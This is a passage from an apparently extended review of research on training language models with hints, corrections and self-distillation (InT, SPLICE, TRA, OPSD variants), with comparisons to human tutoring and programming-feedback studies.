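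Still, InT did better than GRPO alone on all four tests, whereas imitating reference solutions first did worse on all four. Yang and colleagues connect this difference to how probable each kind of text was for the model before training. Most of an InT trace is text the model generated, so fine-tuning on it changes the model less than fine-tuning on a reference solution.

### SPLICE's tutor, demonstrator and student

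InT corrects an attempt once, after it has failed. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, introduce a method called SPLICE that keeps correcting a solution until it succeeds. It uses three models:

- The demonstrator, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, writes the reasoning trace and the solution.
- The tutor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with smaller Gemini models for some jobs, sees a human-written reference solution. It checks the demonstrator's work and writes hints.
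- The student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trains on the finished traces and takes no part in writing them.

POPE and HiLL put hints in the prompt of the model they are training, but SPLICE never puts them in its student's prompt. SPLICE corrects the demonstrator's mistakes, whereas DAgger and InT correct the student's own. A smaller student may make different mistakes from the demonstrator's.

The tutor first divides the reference solution into small steps. When the demonstrator finishes a solution, the tutor judges it five times, without seeing the reasoning trace, and accepts it only if it passes every time. Otherwise, the tutor counts how many of the small steps the solution gets right. It treats a count higher than any earlier one as progress and any other count as a stall.

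The tutor then cuts the trace after the last constructive paragraph, such as one that derives a correct step, sets a useful subgoal or identifies an error. This removes any later paragraphs that only repeat earlier work or jump to a conclusion. The remaining trace can still contain errors, because a wrong paragraph stays if a constructive one comes after it.

### Five levels of hint

The tutor adds a hint about the first missing or incorrect step in the solution. In the invented example below, the demonstrator has to prove that n(n + 1)(n + 2) is always divisible by 6. It has shown that the product is even but can't finish the proof.

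| Level | What the hint gives | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The next goal | Show that the product is divisible by 3. |
| 1 | The specific claim to establish | Show that one of the three numbers is a multiple of 3. |
| 2 | A method | Look at the remainder when n is divided by 3, and check each case. |
| 3 | An outline of the argument | Find the multiple of 3 for remainders 0, 1 and 2, then combine this with the product being even. |
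| 4 | The missing step, worked out | If n = 3k, n is a multiple of 3. If n = 3k + 1, n + 2 is. If n = 3k + 2, n + 1 is. |

The hint level starts at 0, rises by one after a stall and falls by one after progress. If the solution gets 2, 2, 3, 1 and 5 steps right in successive rounds, the hints given after those rounds are at levels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The fourth round is a stall because its count is below the earlier best of 3. SPLICE drops a problem that is still unsolved after 15 rounds.

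At first, the demonstrator often ended its reasoning right after a hint, or wrote "Wait" or "But" and returned to its old approach. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore have the tutor rewrite each hint in the demonstrator's style, as if it were part of the demonstrator's own reasoning, which also hides where the idea came from. Each hint begins with a statement that the reasoning isn't finished and something to check. For 200 tokens after the hint, the software also prevents the demonstrator from ending its reasoning or using listed words such as "wait", "but", "actually" and "alternatively". Several of these are among the uncertainty words that Kim and colleagues counted.

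### Repaired traces compared with unaided successes

Mahdavi and colleagues ran SPLICE on 2,500 competition problems and got 2,130 accepted traces. Of these traces, 768 are for problems the demonstrator solved on the first try without hints, and the other 1,362 contain at least one hint. On the remaining 370 problems, the demonstrator ignored or contradicted the hints until it ran out of rounds.

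The researchers fine-tuned five copies of the student, each on a different set of traces. They tested the copies without hints on 90 AIME problems and 45 olympiad problems that require proofs, with 32 attempts at each proof. Three AI models graded the proofs from 0 to 7, and their combined grades correlated at 0.80 with human grades on a separate set of 90 proofs.

| Traces used for fine-tuning | Number of traces | AIME | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more, of 1,440 |
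|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided traces, right or wrong | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unaided successes only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All accepted SPLICE traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE without defective traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| SPLICE without defective or over-hinted traces | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

The tutor had garbled most of the defective traces while trying to shorten them. With all the defective traces removed, SPLICE beat training on all unaided traces by 3.9 points on AIME, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 6.9. The mean proof score rose from 0.97 to 1.15, though about two thirds of the attempts still scored below 1.

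SPLICE also beat training only on unaided successes, by 4.6 points on AIME and 0.11 on proofs, though the proof difference is less certain because its interval runs from −0.01 to 0.23. The comparison also favours SPLICE because the set of successes is less than half as large and leaves out every problem the demonstrator failed the first time. Mahdavi and colleagues say that this set can't be enlarged, but they gave the demonstrator only one unaided attempt at each problem, while SPLICE allowed up to 15 rounds. More unaided attempts would probably have yielded solutions to more problems and a fairer comparison.

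### Over-hinting and proofs that never end

Many of the fine-tuned students' proof attempts became repetitive and never reached a written solution. The testing software cut these attempts off, at the start of the repetition where possible, and gave the student up to 5,000 more tokens to write its proof.

Mahdavi and colleagues suspected that the student had learned this behaviour from traces in which the tutor reached the maximum hint level without getting further progress. When they removed these 219 traces, the number of attempts that ended naturally rose from 820 to 927 of 1,440, while the scores barely changed. They had predicted this effect from the records of how SPLICE produced the traces, which makes a coincidence less likely. But each result comes from one training run, and they didn't try removing 219 other traces for comparison. Hints can't be the only cause, since the student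 trained on unaided successes finished just 827 attempts, while the one trained on all unaided traces finished 1,268.

SPLICE's results also depend on these unfinished attempts. Of the 41 SPLICE proofs that scored 6 or more, 24 came from attempts that the software had cut short. Among attempts that ended naturally, SPLICE had 17 such proofs and training on all unaided traces had 20. If every unfinished attempt had scored zero, the mean would have been about 0.64 for SPLICE and 0.87 for the unaided traces. Removing the over-hinted traces would have raised SPLICE's mean to 0.75. Stopping a repetition gives the student no mathematical help, and a developer could do it in a finished product too, but without it SPLICE would have made the student worse at proofs.

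### Hints the student writes for itself

The SPLICE student learned to write hints itself. On the proof problems, 30.5% of its attempts contained a passage resembling one of the tutor's hints, though no tutor was present. The share was 23.1% when the over-hinted traces were removed from the training data, and students trained on traces without hints wrote no such passages.

To see what happens around these "self-hints", Mahdavi and colleagues measured predictive entropy (−Σ p log p, where p is each next-token probability), which is high when a model gives similar probabilities to many possible next tokens. They counted the tokens where entropy exceeded 2 nats, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The table shows how often this happened when the student processed the same text before and after fine-tuning.

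| Part of the SPLICE student's trace | Before fine-tuning, per 1,000 tokens | After fine-tuning, per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Self-hints | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| Up to three paragraphs after a self-hint | 17.3 | 35.0 |

Fine-tuning made the student more certain in ordinary text but less certain just after a self-hint, where it seems to have more plausible ways to continue. Kaur and colleagues, by contrast, found that a teacher with the full solution left fewer places where several continuations were plausible.

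The student may have learned when to look for another approach, but Mahdavi and colleagues say their analysis does not show that this caused the higher scores. Attempts with a self-hint averaged 1.48, compared with 1.00 for the rest, but self-hints were most common on problems the student found moderately difficult. Among attempts at the same problem, the advantage shrank to 0.16. A better test, which they have not run, would exclude the hint tokens from the fine-tuning loss and check whether the gains remain.

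### Leaving the mistake in the training text

InT and SPLICE train a model on what to write instead of a mistake, but mostly not on how to recover after making one. The alternative is to train on the mistake and the recovery together. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. They inserted wrong steps into the solutions, each followed by a marker that withdrew it and then the right step. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On problems that needed 23, models trained on error-free solutions reached 78% accuracy, while those trained on solutions with corrected mistakes reached about 94%. Both groups trained on the same amount of text, so the second group saw fewer problems.

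A model trained on solutions that included wrong steps still wrote mostly correct ones, because a correct step remained the most common next step in training. When an error had a 20% chance of being inserted before each step, the trained model withdrew fewer than 0.3 steps per problem. Excluding the wrong steps from the training loss was unnecessary.

Ye and colleagues also tried deleting mistakes as they happened. Software that detected wrong steps with 99% accuracy made a model trained on error-free solutions replace them, but the model's accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that going back to just before a mistake doesn't help much if the model is no more likely to write a correct step the second time.

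In the artificial problems, the only kind of mistake was trying to calculate a quantity before the model had the numbers it depends on, and the correction always came immediately. Mistakes in real reasoning are more varied and can go unnoticed for many steps.

### Can fine-tuning teach recovery?

Ye and colleagues concluded that developers should include mistakes and corrections from the start of training. Adding such examples later, by adjusting a small number of extra weights, didn't improve accuracy much. Adjusting all the weights worked, but it took about as much computing as the original training.

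Later work suggests that ordinary language models may already have some of this ability. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models correct mistakes in their own earlier output. DeepSeek-V3 scored 57%, but adding the word "Wait" after the mistake raised this to 90%, almost the same as the score of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning such a model may only need to make it check its work more often.

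In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) got large gains from fine-tuning on failures. Their models learned to continue, finish or go back to an earlier step and give a reason. They solved 17 percentage points more of a mixed set of small Sudoku puzzles than models fine-tuned only on correct solutions, and 13 points more problems about stacking blocks. The gain was 72.7 points in a maze-like task where a wrong turn may become apparent only several moves later. Fine-tuning the Sudoku models adjusted only a small number of extra weights, as in Ye and colleagues' unsuccessful experiments, but these models had already trained on much more varied text. At test time, software also helped them by removing an abandoned branch from their view whenever they chose to go back.

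Learning to predict corrections doesn't always make a model better at recovering from mistakes. In a pilot experiment in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a stronger model marked the mistakes in failed attempts, and a teacher that could see the solution wrote corrections. After training on these, the student assigned higher probabilities to corrections for new problems but did not reliably recover from mistakes more often. The test could easily have missed a real improvement, because it had only 20 to 25 problems per model and the student could already solve about 90% of them. Even so, the result makes some of Yang and colleagues' evidence less convincing, since they took a similar rise in probability as a sign that their model had learned to correct itself.

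### Agents that can't erase what they did

Learning from visible mistakes matters more for an agent that operates a desktop computer than for a model that writes proofs. A wrong entry in a saved file stays there until someone fixes it, while a wrong paragraph in a proof does no harm if the model stops relying on it.

Some developers delete these mistakes from the training data anyway. In *CUA-Master* (2026), a model finds the earliest wrong step in a failed task, and the software restores the computer to its state before that step. The agent tries again from there, and the training data include only the successful branch. In *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, a teacher model takes over when the student goes wrong, and the training data include the student's mistake, the teacher's judgment of it and the recovery.

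Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, compared the two kinds of training data. They first had agents continue tasks in which the agents had already made a mistake. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered in only 0.35% of cases, and even GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in fewer than a quarter. Further fine-tuning the Qwen model on successful runs raised its success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% on tasks without an earlier mistake, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%.

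Hu and colleagues then created training examples in which an early mistake affected later work in other programs. They gave the agent increasingly strong hints until it repaired the damage, then removed the hints before fine-tuning on the result. This raised the recovery rate by 9.98 percentage points. It also raised the success rate on tasks without an earlier mistake to 24.5%. But recovery did not improve when the agent took over the task 20 or more steps after the mistake. The agent could see only its last 20 screenshots, so by then the mistake was dropping out of view.

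## Whether the content of the hint matters

Targeted correction could raise a model's scores by changing how it answers in general, for example by making it reason for longer, without teaching it the corrected step or making it dependent on hints. In that case, a hint about the wrong problem could work as well as a hint about the right one. In several self-distillation experiments from 2026, hints about the wrong problem did work as well, and some models improved more when their teacher had no hint. Much of the improvement in these experiments seems to come from abilities the models already had.

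### Tutors who stopped explaining

Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, tested whether students learn from what tutors tell them or from what tutoring gets them to do. They recruited 11 nursing and biology students who knew the subject but had never tutored. Each spent about 1.8 hours helping an eighth-grader through an 86-sentence text on the human circulatory system, however they liked. A week later, each tutor worked through the text with a different eighth-grader, under instructions to hold back explanations and feedback and to ask open questions such as "What's going on here?"

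The tutors largely complied. Explanatory statements fell from an average of 327 per session to 7, and feedback from 94 to 44. The students still did about as well on the test.

| Type of test question | Ordinary tutoring | Tutors held back |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stated in the text | 64% | 65% |
| Answer combines several sentences | 45% | 46% |
| Answer needs an understanding of the whole system | 35% | 33% |
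| Everyday health question | 31% | 41% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only 11 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable one. Chi and colleagues also had no group that read the text without a tutor. In an earlier experiment with a nearly identical text, 14 students prompted by a researcher to explain each sentence did better than 10 who read it twice, by 0.37 standard deviations, so prompting probably teaches something.

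The tutors who held back still helped, giving more than three times as many hints and leading questions as before. Most of their prompts referred to the material. Their students talked nearly twice as much and read from the text about 100 times per session, compared with about 12 in ordinary tutoring.

The content of the explanations did matter for particular facts. In the ordinary sessions, nine tutors happened to give away some of the test answers, and their students scored 75% on those questions. Other students, whom the same tutors only prompted, scored 44%. Since the two groups had similar scores overall, the prompted students must have done better on the remaining questions. Prompting seems to have got them to work out more for themselves.

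### A solution to the wrong problem

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, removed the relevant content from a hint more completely. In OPSD, the form of self-distillation that uses reference solutions, the teacher sees the solution to the problem the student is attempting. Ichihara and colleagues instead showed the teacher a different mathematics problem with its solution, told it that this was neither a solution nor a hint, and kept the rest of the training the same.

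The solution to a different problem led to a higher score than the problem's own solution in eight of nine comparisons across three Qwen3 models and three competitions. The advantage was largest on Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off for both teacher and student.

| Qwen3-8B | Before training | Right solution | Another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.5% | 45.0% | 55.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.0% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
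| HMMT 2025 | 11.8% | 16.2% | 25.6% |

The size of this advantage is uncertain because Ichihara and colleagues trained each version only once. All three scores in a column come from the same run, so a lucky run would raise all three. On Qwen3-4B, the advantage was 7.6 points on AIME 2025 but less than a point on the other two competitions. Still, a student can't have learned how to solve a problem from the solution to a different one, so improvement after OPSD doesn't show that the student learned from the reference solution.

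Ichihara and colleagues then varied what the teacher saw while training Qwen3-4B, again with thinking mode off.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 23.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| Nothing | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| The final answer | 18.7% | 17.9% | 9.2% |
| The right solution | 30.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% | 30.6% | 16.1% |
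| The same algebra solution every time | 35.8% | 31.9% | 17.7% |
| That algebra solution with an error and a wrong answer | 36.0% | 34.9% | 18.0% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% | 20.2% | 8.7% |

Repeating one algebra solution throughout training was enough to improve the model, even when the solution was wrong. But physics solutions made the model worse than it was before training, and many of its responses became repetitive and never ended. The physics examples differed from the mathematics ones in more than their subject, so it isn't clear which property of a mathematics solution the teacher needs.

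The model lost almost all its accuracy when trained with no hint, which is hard to explain. As *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* points out, a teacher with the same weights, prompt and thinking mode as the student makes the same predictions, so training should change nothing. Something other than the hint must have caused the collapse, perhaps a small difference in the prompts that the loss function amplified. The worked example of 1 + 1 led to a similar collapse, with responses averaging 19,000 tokens, compared with 7,000 after training with ordinary mathematics examples. A full mathematics solution may therefore have helped partly by keeping this training stable, whatever its content.

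Longer reasoning can explain only some of the results. On Qwen3-8B, the two kinds of solution led to similar scores when responses had to be short, and training with another problem's solution led to higher scores only when responses could be longer. On Qwen3-4B, the model trained with other problems' solutions scored higher with shorter responses.

### What a thinking teacher adds

Ichihara and colleagues got a different result on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, which improved even when the teacher saw only the answer or no hint at all. In these runs, they turned thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student, as in the original OPSD method. A thinking teacher makes different predictions from a non-thinking student even when both see the same problem, so the student can learn from the teacher without a hint. Adhinarta and colleagues had already seen a thinking teacher help Qwen3-8B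 more without the solution than with it.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* audited self-distillation on three Qwen3 models, varying the solution and the thinking modes separately, with three training runs for each combination. Standard OPSD produced no lasting improvement when the teacher, the student and the final test all used the same mode. The largest gains came when the teacher had thinking mode on and the student had it off in both training and testing.

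In that setting, students whose teachers had the solution led by only one or two points after 20 updates. By 100 updates, students whose teachers had no solution were ahead by 15.2 points on Qwen3-4B and 8.6 on Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of competition problems. On Qwen3-1.7B they led by 1.4 points, which could be chance. Whether the teacher had seen the solution made little difference when students were tested with thinking mode on.

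The audit calls this pattern "reasoning arbitrage". The same weights already reason better with thinking mode on, and self-distillation carries some of that reasoning over to answers with thinking mode off, without needing new information about the problem.

But only some of the ability carried over. The audit also trained models repeatedly on problems they had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking mode off. Afterward, they solved these problems in 3% to 7% of attempts with thinking mode off and 62% to 78% with it on. The sets contained 11 to 60 problems, so even 16 passes amounted to at most about 30 updates, and longer training might have transferred more.

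### Six hints with the same answer

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, measured how much a hint adds when the teacher already has thinking mode on. (This is a different group from the developers of Scaf-GRPO.) They wrote or extracted six hints for each of 5,319 mathematics problems. The six hints for a problem all end with the same correct answer but contain different amounts of reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student, then tested it on 384 other problems with thinking mode on.

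| Hint shown to the teacher | Average length in tokens | Gain over the original model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.7 |
| Answer only | 13 | 2.4 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.2 |
| Key steps in order | 284 | 2.8 |
| Clean solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.5 |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.4 |

The model made more than half of the largest gain without any hint. The clean solution added another 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.4. That benefit is statistically significant on its own, but not after Zhang and colleagues corrected for comparing six hints with no hint, which gives six chances of a lucky result. Longer hints were not consistently better. The model gained less from a full trace than from a clean solution, although the trace is more than nine times as long.

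The hint made a clearer difference on SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. After 50 updates, the version trained with full traces scored 2.0 points higher than the version trained without hints. After 100 updates, all the trained versions scored below the original model, though the one trained with full traces had lost the least. The advantage at 50 updates also reversed when Zhang and colleagues tested the model with thinking mode off, with the full-trace version scoring 10.6 points lower than the version trained without hints.

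Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of Ichihara and colleagues' experiment, replacing each hint with one of equal length from another problem. This lowered the score by about two points for both types of hint they tested, the clean solution and the key steps, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With the irrelevant hints, the model still improved a little on the original, but no more than it did without a hint. Relevant hints gave a slight benefit in this experiment.

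The two groups' results are less contradictory than they appear. Ichihara and colleagues' closest experiment to Zhang and colleagues' used Qwen3-1.7B, and each competition had only 30 problems, too few to reliably detect a two-point difference. Ichihara and colleagues' largest gains came from bigger models with thinking mode off, which had much more room to improve. Zhang and colleagues trained only once with each irrelevant hint, so their two-point difference needs replication.

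### When the same hints do harm

The student's own attempts mattered more than the choice of hint. In the experiments above, the student practised with thinking mode off and wrote at most 1,024 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also had it practise with thinking mode on, which made its attempts much longer, while keeping the problems, hints and final test the same. After 50 updates, all three hints tried on Qwen3-1.7B (the answer, the clean solution and the full trace) now left it scoring below the original model. Full traces also harmed SmolLM3-3B.

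This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' finding that self-distillation harms models that already write long reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues' experiment also shows that the same hint can help or harm the same model, depending on which attempts the teacher responds to. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, because the mode, the length of the attempts and the share of each attempt used in training all changed together. Training used only the first 1,024 tokens of each attempt, which covered all of a short attempt but only the opening of a long one.

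Zhang and colleagues tested whether the short training window was the problem by extending it to 4,096 tokens in one version and spreading four short windows across the attempt in another. When they compared all three versions after 25 updates, the new ones scored less than a point above the original. The improvement had seemed to be about four points when they compared each version's best checkpoint, but the new versions had stopped after 25 updates and the original after 50.

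They also tried removing the training signal at uncertainty words, in case discouraging those words was limiting the student. The student kept using them about as often as before, and its accuracy didn't improve.

### Hints that reveal less

If a solution's details matter so little, a much vaguer hint might be enough. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a full solution, averaging 657 tokens, with three kinds of short hint, averaging 18 to 39 tokens. One names a strategy, one suggests a way of looking at the problem, and one gives only the problem's category (the area of mathematics and the kind of object involved). The researchers told the model that wrote the short hints not to include the answer. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

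| Hint shown to the teacher | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Way of looking at the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The category gives the teacher almost no information that isn't already in the problem, but it did about as well as the full solution on the smallest model and slightly better on the other two. When Tian and colleagues repeated this comparison with three training runs, the category was ahead in all three on both larger models, by an average of 1.0 point on Qwen3-4B and 0.5 on Qwen3-8B. These figures use the best of eight checkpoints for each competition. At the final checkpoint, the category's average lead on Qwen3-8B was 0.2 points, and it was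 ahead in only one of the three runs.

Like HiLL's conceptual hints, the short hints leave more of the work to the model. But HiLL uses such hints to prevent copying, and that reason doesn't apply in self-distillation, where the student never sees the hint. Tian and colleagues suggest instead that a full solution may tie the teacher to one method, which is a disadvantage when the student has chosen another. They also suggest that a small model may need the worked steps because it can't reconstruct them from a vague hint.

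Both explanations are plausible, but the differences they would account for are small. Tian and colleagues used a thinking teacher, and their main comparison doesn't include a student trained without a hint. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such a student might have made much of the same progress. For each of the three models, the best hint also varied across four further tests, which covered mathematics in other languages, science and logic puzzles.

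### Training away from the hinted teacher

He and colleagues make the strongest claim that the hint's content is irrelevant. They argue that OPSD works because it moves the student away from the hinted teacher, and that a cap on each token's contribution to the loss causes this movement.

Let T(x) and S(x) be the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token x, and let C be the teacher's total probability for all tokens whose contribution, T(x) · log(T(x)/S(x)), exceeds the cap. He and colleagues prove that the update is the same as if the student were learning from a new target R, where

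R(x) = C · S(x) for a capped token, and

R(x) = T(x) + C · S(x) for any other token.

C is less than 1 whenever the teacher gives some probability to a token below the cap. The target for a capped token is then lower than the student's current probability for it, so training makes the student less likely to produce that token, even though the teacher recommends it.

How often this happens depends on the cap. The cap in He and colleagues' experiments is one ten-millionth, which affects almost every token the teacher prefers. Zhang and colleagues and the audit set it at 0.05. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 22% and the student gives it 20%, the contribution is about 0.021, which exceeds only the lower cap. The reversal should therefore be strongest in He and colleagues' experiments, and it may explain less of the other results.

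To test their explanation, they reversed the teacher deliberately. Their method, Teacher Reversal Alignment (TRA), gives the student a target proportional to

S(x) · (S(x)/T(x))ⁿ,

where n sets the strength of the reversal. In the earlier tool example, the student gave 60% to a missing tool and 30% to the right one, while the teacher, which had the reminder, gave them 5% and 85%. With n = 1, the reversed target is 97% for the missing tool and 1% for the right one. With n = 0.1, it is 68% and 24%.

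This would be a very poor way to correct a tool call, but it greatly improved mathematics scores. With thinking mode off throughout, Qwen3-4B rose from 23.1% to 55.8% on AIME 2024 with n = 1. But within 60 updates, every response from all three models ran to the limit of about 32,000 tokens without finishing, and accuracy fell to zero. With n = 0.1, the models' responses lengthened more slowly and their scores rose higher.

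He and colleagues then gave the teacher solutions to unrelated problems and reversed it again. After 30 updates with n = 1, the three models reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%, above their peaks of 34.2%, 55.8% and 62.9% with the right solutions. The unrelated solutions may have done better because they altered the teacher's predictions less, which would make the reversal gentler.

The two kinds of solution mostly altered the same predictions. He and colleagues looked at tokens whose probability changed noticeably with both, and more than 91% changed in the same direction. With either solution, the teacher became less likely to use "maybe", "however", "wait" and "check", which were among the words most often affected. Moving away from such a teacher therefore encourages the student to keep considering alternatives and checking its work.

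Longer responses alone did not produce the improvement. When the teacher saw only an answer that matched the student's, reversal lengthened Qwen3-1.7B's responses from 3,900 tokens to 32,700, but its best score was only about two points higher than its original one. The model mainly learned to delay the end of its response, which did little for its reasoning. When the answer didn't match, the responses shrank to about three tokens.

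He and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher could be less useful when it saw the solution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, without the cap, toward the predictions of a larger model. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks when the teacher saw only the problem and 51.2% when the teacher also saw the solution.

### Existing ability and thinking mode

TRA's gains look different when compared with the scores these models get with thinking mode on. The last column's scores for the original models come from Tian and colleagues, and the averages of those scores are close to the ones Zhao and colleagues reported for the same models.

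| Model and test | Original model, thinking off | After TRA, thinking off | Original model, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 14.4% | 41.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 23.1% | 67.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 27.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 6.9% | 31.3% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 19.2% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 19.4% | 60.4% | 66.9% |

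The models gained up to 47 points, but each still scored below what it could already score with thinking mode on. He and colleagues chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which somewhat inflates the results on that test, but the pattern is the same on AIME 2025.

This is good evidence that the training brought out an ability the model already had. Moving away from a solution to an unrelated problem gives the student no information about how to solve its own, and TRA doesn't reward correct answers either, so the knowledge must already have been in the model's weights. After training only on mathematics, the models also gained 11 to 15 points on a science benchmark and 2 to 6 on a logic benchmark.

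The other groups found signs of the same thing. Zhang and colleagues' largest gains were on problems that the original model never solved in four attempts with thinking mode off, but solved 62% of the time with it on. In Ichihara and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, training with solutions to other problems raised average accuracy but slightly lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 12 attempts. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. But on Qwen3-8B, that share rose from 58% to 80% on AIME 2024. Thinking mode was off, and the original model may well have solved those extra problems with it on, so the rise does not necessarily show a new ability.

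He and colleagues conclude that hinted teachers were "never about teaching knowledge". Their experiments support this for Qwen3 models trained and tested with thinking mode off. These models have a large ability that goes unused in that setting, so training could improve them by releasing it. A model with no better mode would test the conclusion more rigorously.

### Where the right hint still made a difference

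The audit gives clear evidence that the teacher itself can use a relevant solution. For each model, it took 50 attempts that had already gone wrong and had the teacher continue from just after the mistake. The table shows how often the teacher repaired or abandoned the mistake and reached a valid solution.

| What the teacher saw besides the failed attempt | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
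| The problem | 48.5% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| The problem and another problem's solution | 41.5% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| The problem and the right solution | 74.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

The right solution helped a lot, and an irrelevant one hurt. But the teacher may have recovered by following the reference solution without working out what was wrong. When the audit asked the same models whether a partial attempt was correct so far, they flagged only 13% to 26% of the wrong ones, even when given the solution. This may be one reason the student gains so little of the teacher's advantage. In self-distillation, the teacher only assigns probabilities to the student's words, and a teacher that doesn't recognise a mistake may not assign lower probabilities to it.

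The audit also found that a relevant solution can help the student if training discounts predictions that depend on the solution alone. With thinking mode on for both teacher and student, standard OPSD lowered the three models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while Purified OPSD, which applies this discount, raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. A teacher without a hint would have produced no update in this setting, so the hint must have contributed to the gain. A comparison using another problem's solution as the hint would show whether the hint's content was responsible.

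The relevance of the hint also mattered outside self-distillation. In Setlur and colleagues' work, showing the model a solution to another problem helped only when both problems needed the same strategy. Yang and colleagues' model wrote much better corrections when it could see the reference solution.

All the training comparisons of relevant and irrelevant hints in self-distillation trained small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on mathematics. The hints concerned whole problems, and the teacher's predictions affected every part of the attempt that training used. A reminder like Cursor's instead concerns one decision at one turn. A list of tools from another project would not make the teacher more likely to choose the right tool, and training the model away from the teacher's predictions would make the wrong call more likely. A developer could test whether such a reminder teaches anything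 specific by comparing agents trained with the right list, a wrong list and no list.

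## Locating the error and timing the correction

Agents trained on corrections at the turns that caused their failures have done much better than agents given feedback on every turn. But a trainer has to find those turns first, and models often locate the start of the same reasoning error in different places. In studies of students, delayed corrections sometimes worked better than immediate ones.

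### Four versions of a programming tutor

Corbett and Anderson (1990), in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, had a class of 55 students learn Lisp with one of four versions of a software tutor. The first interrupted at every error, explained it, deleted the wrong code and made the student try again. The second only put doubtful code in bold, so students could fix it when they liked. The third checked the code when a student asked. The fourth gave no help, but students could run their code and could see a solution if they gave up after at least five failed tries. The students did 20 exercises and then took a test on paper.

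| Tutor | Test score | Minutes per exercise | Students' rating of difficulty, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 55% | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Errors in bold | 75% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Feedback on request | 75% | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| No help | 70% | 4.5 | 2.8 |

The differences in scores and times were not statistically significant. Some students had dropped out or missed the test, which left the groups unequal in ability, but adjusting for ability did not make the differences significant.

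The less help students got, the easier they thought the exercises were. Those without help also gave the highest ratings of how well they had learned the material, but their ratings barely correlated with their test scores. Only 3 of the 11 students who could have their code checked on request ever asked.

In later work, Corbett and Anderson found that students with immediate feedback finished the exercises fastest, while all three tutored groups did about equally well on tests. In a five-lesson version of the experiment, the tutored groups averaged between 55% and 58% and the untutored group 43%, but the untutored students had failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. These results suggest that the timing of a correction will affect how long practice takes but not later unaided performance, as long as the learner eventually reaches a working solution.

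### When immediate feedback led to more errors

Schooler and Anderson (1990) found a drawback to immediate feedback in another study of Lisp students, *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*. They gave some beginners feedback at each error and others only after they completed an expression. The next day, everyone solved new problems without the tutor's feedback.

In the first of three experiments, the immediate group finished training about 40% faster and did no worse the next day. But the delayed feedback appeared as soon as an expression was complete, so students had little chance to check their work and caught only 7% of their errors before the tutor did. In the second experiment, with 32 new students, the tutor waited until the student submitted the expression. The software also made revisions easier.

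| Second experiment | Immediate feedback | Delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Time on training problems | 1,390 seconds | 1,699 seconds |
| Time on the next day's problems | 1,727 seconds | 1,156 seconds |
| Errors on the next day's problems | 45.3 | 22.0 |

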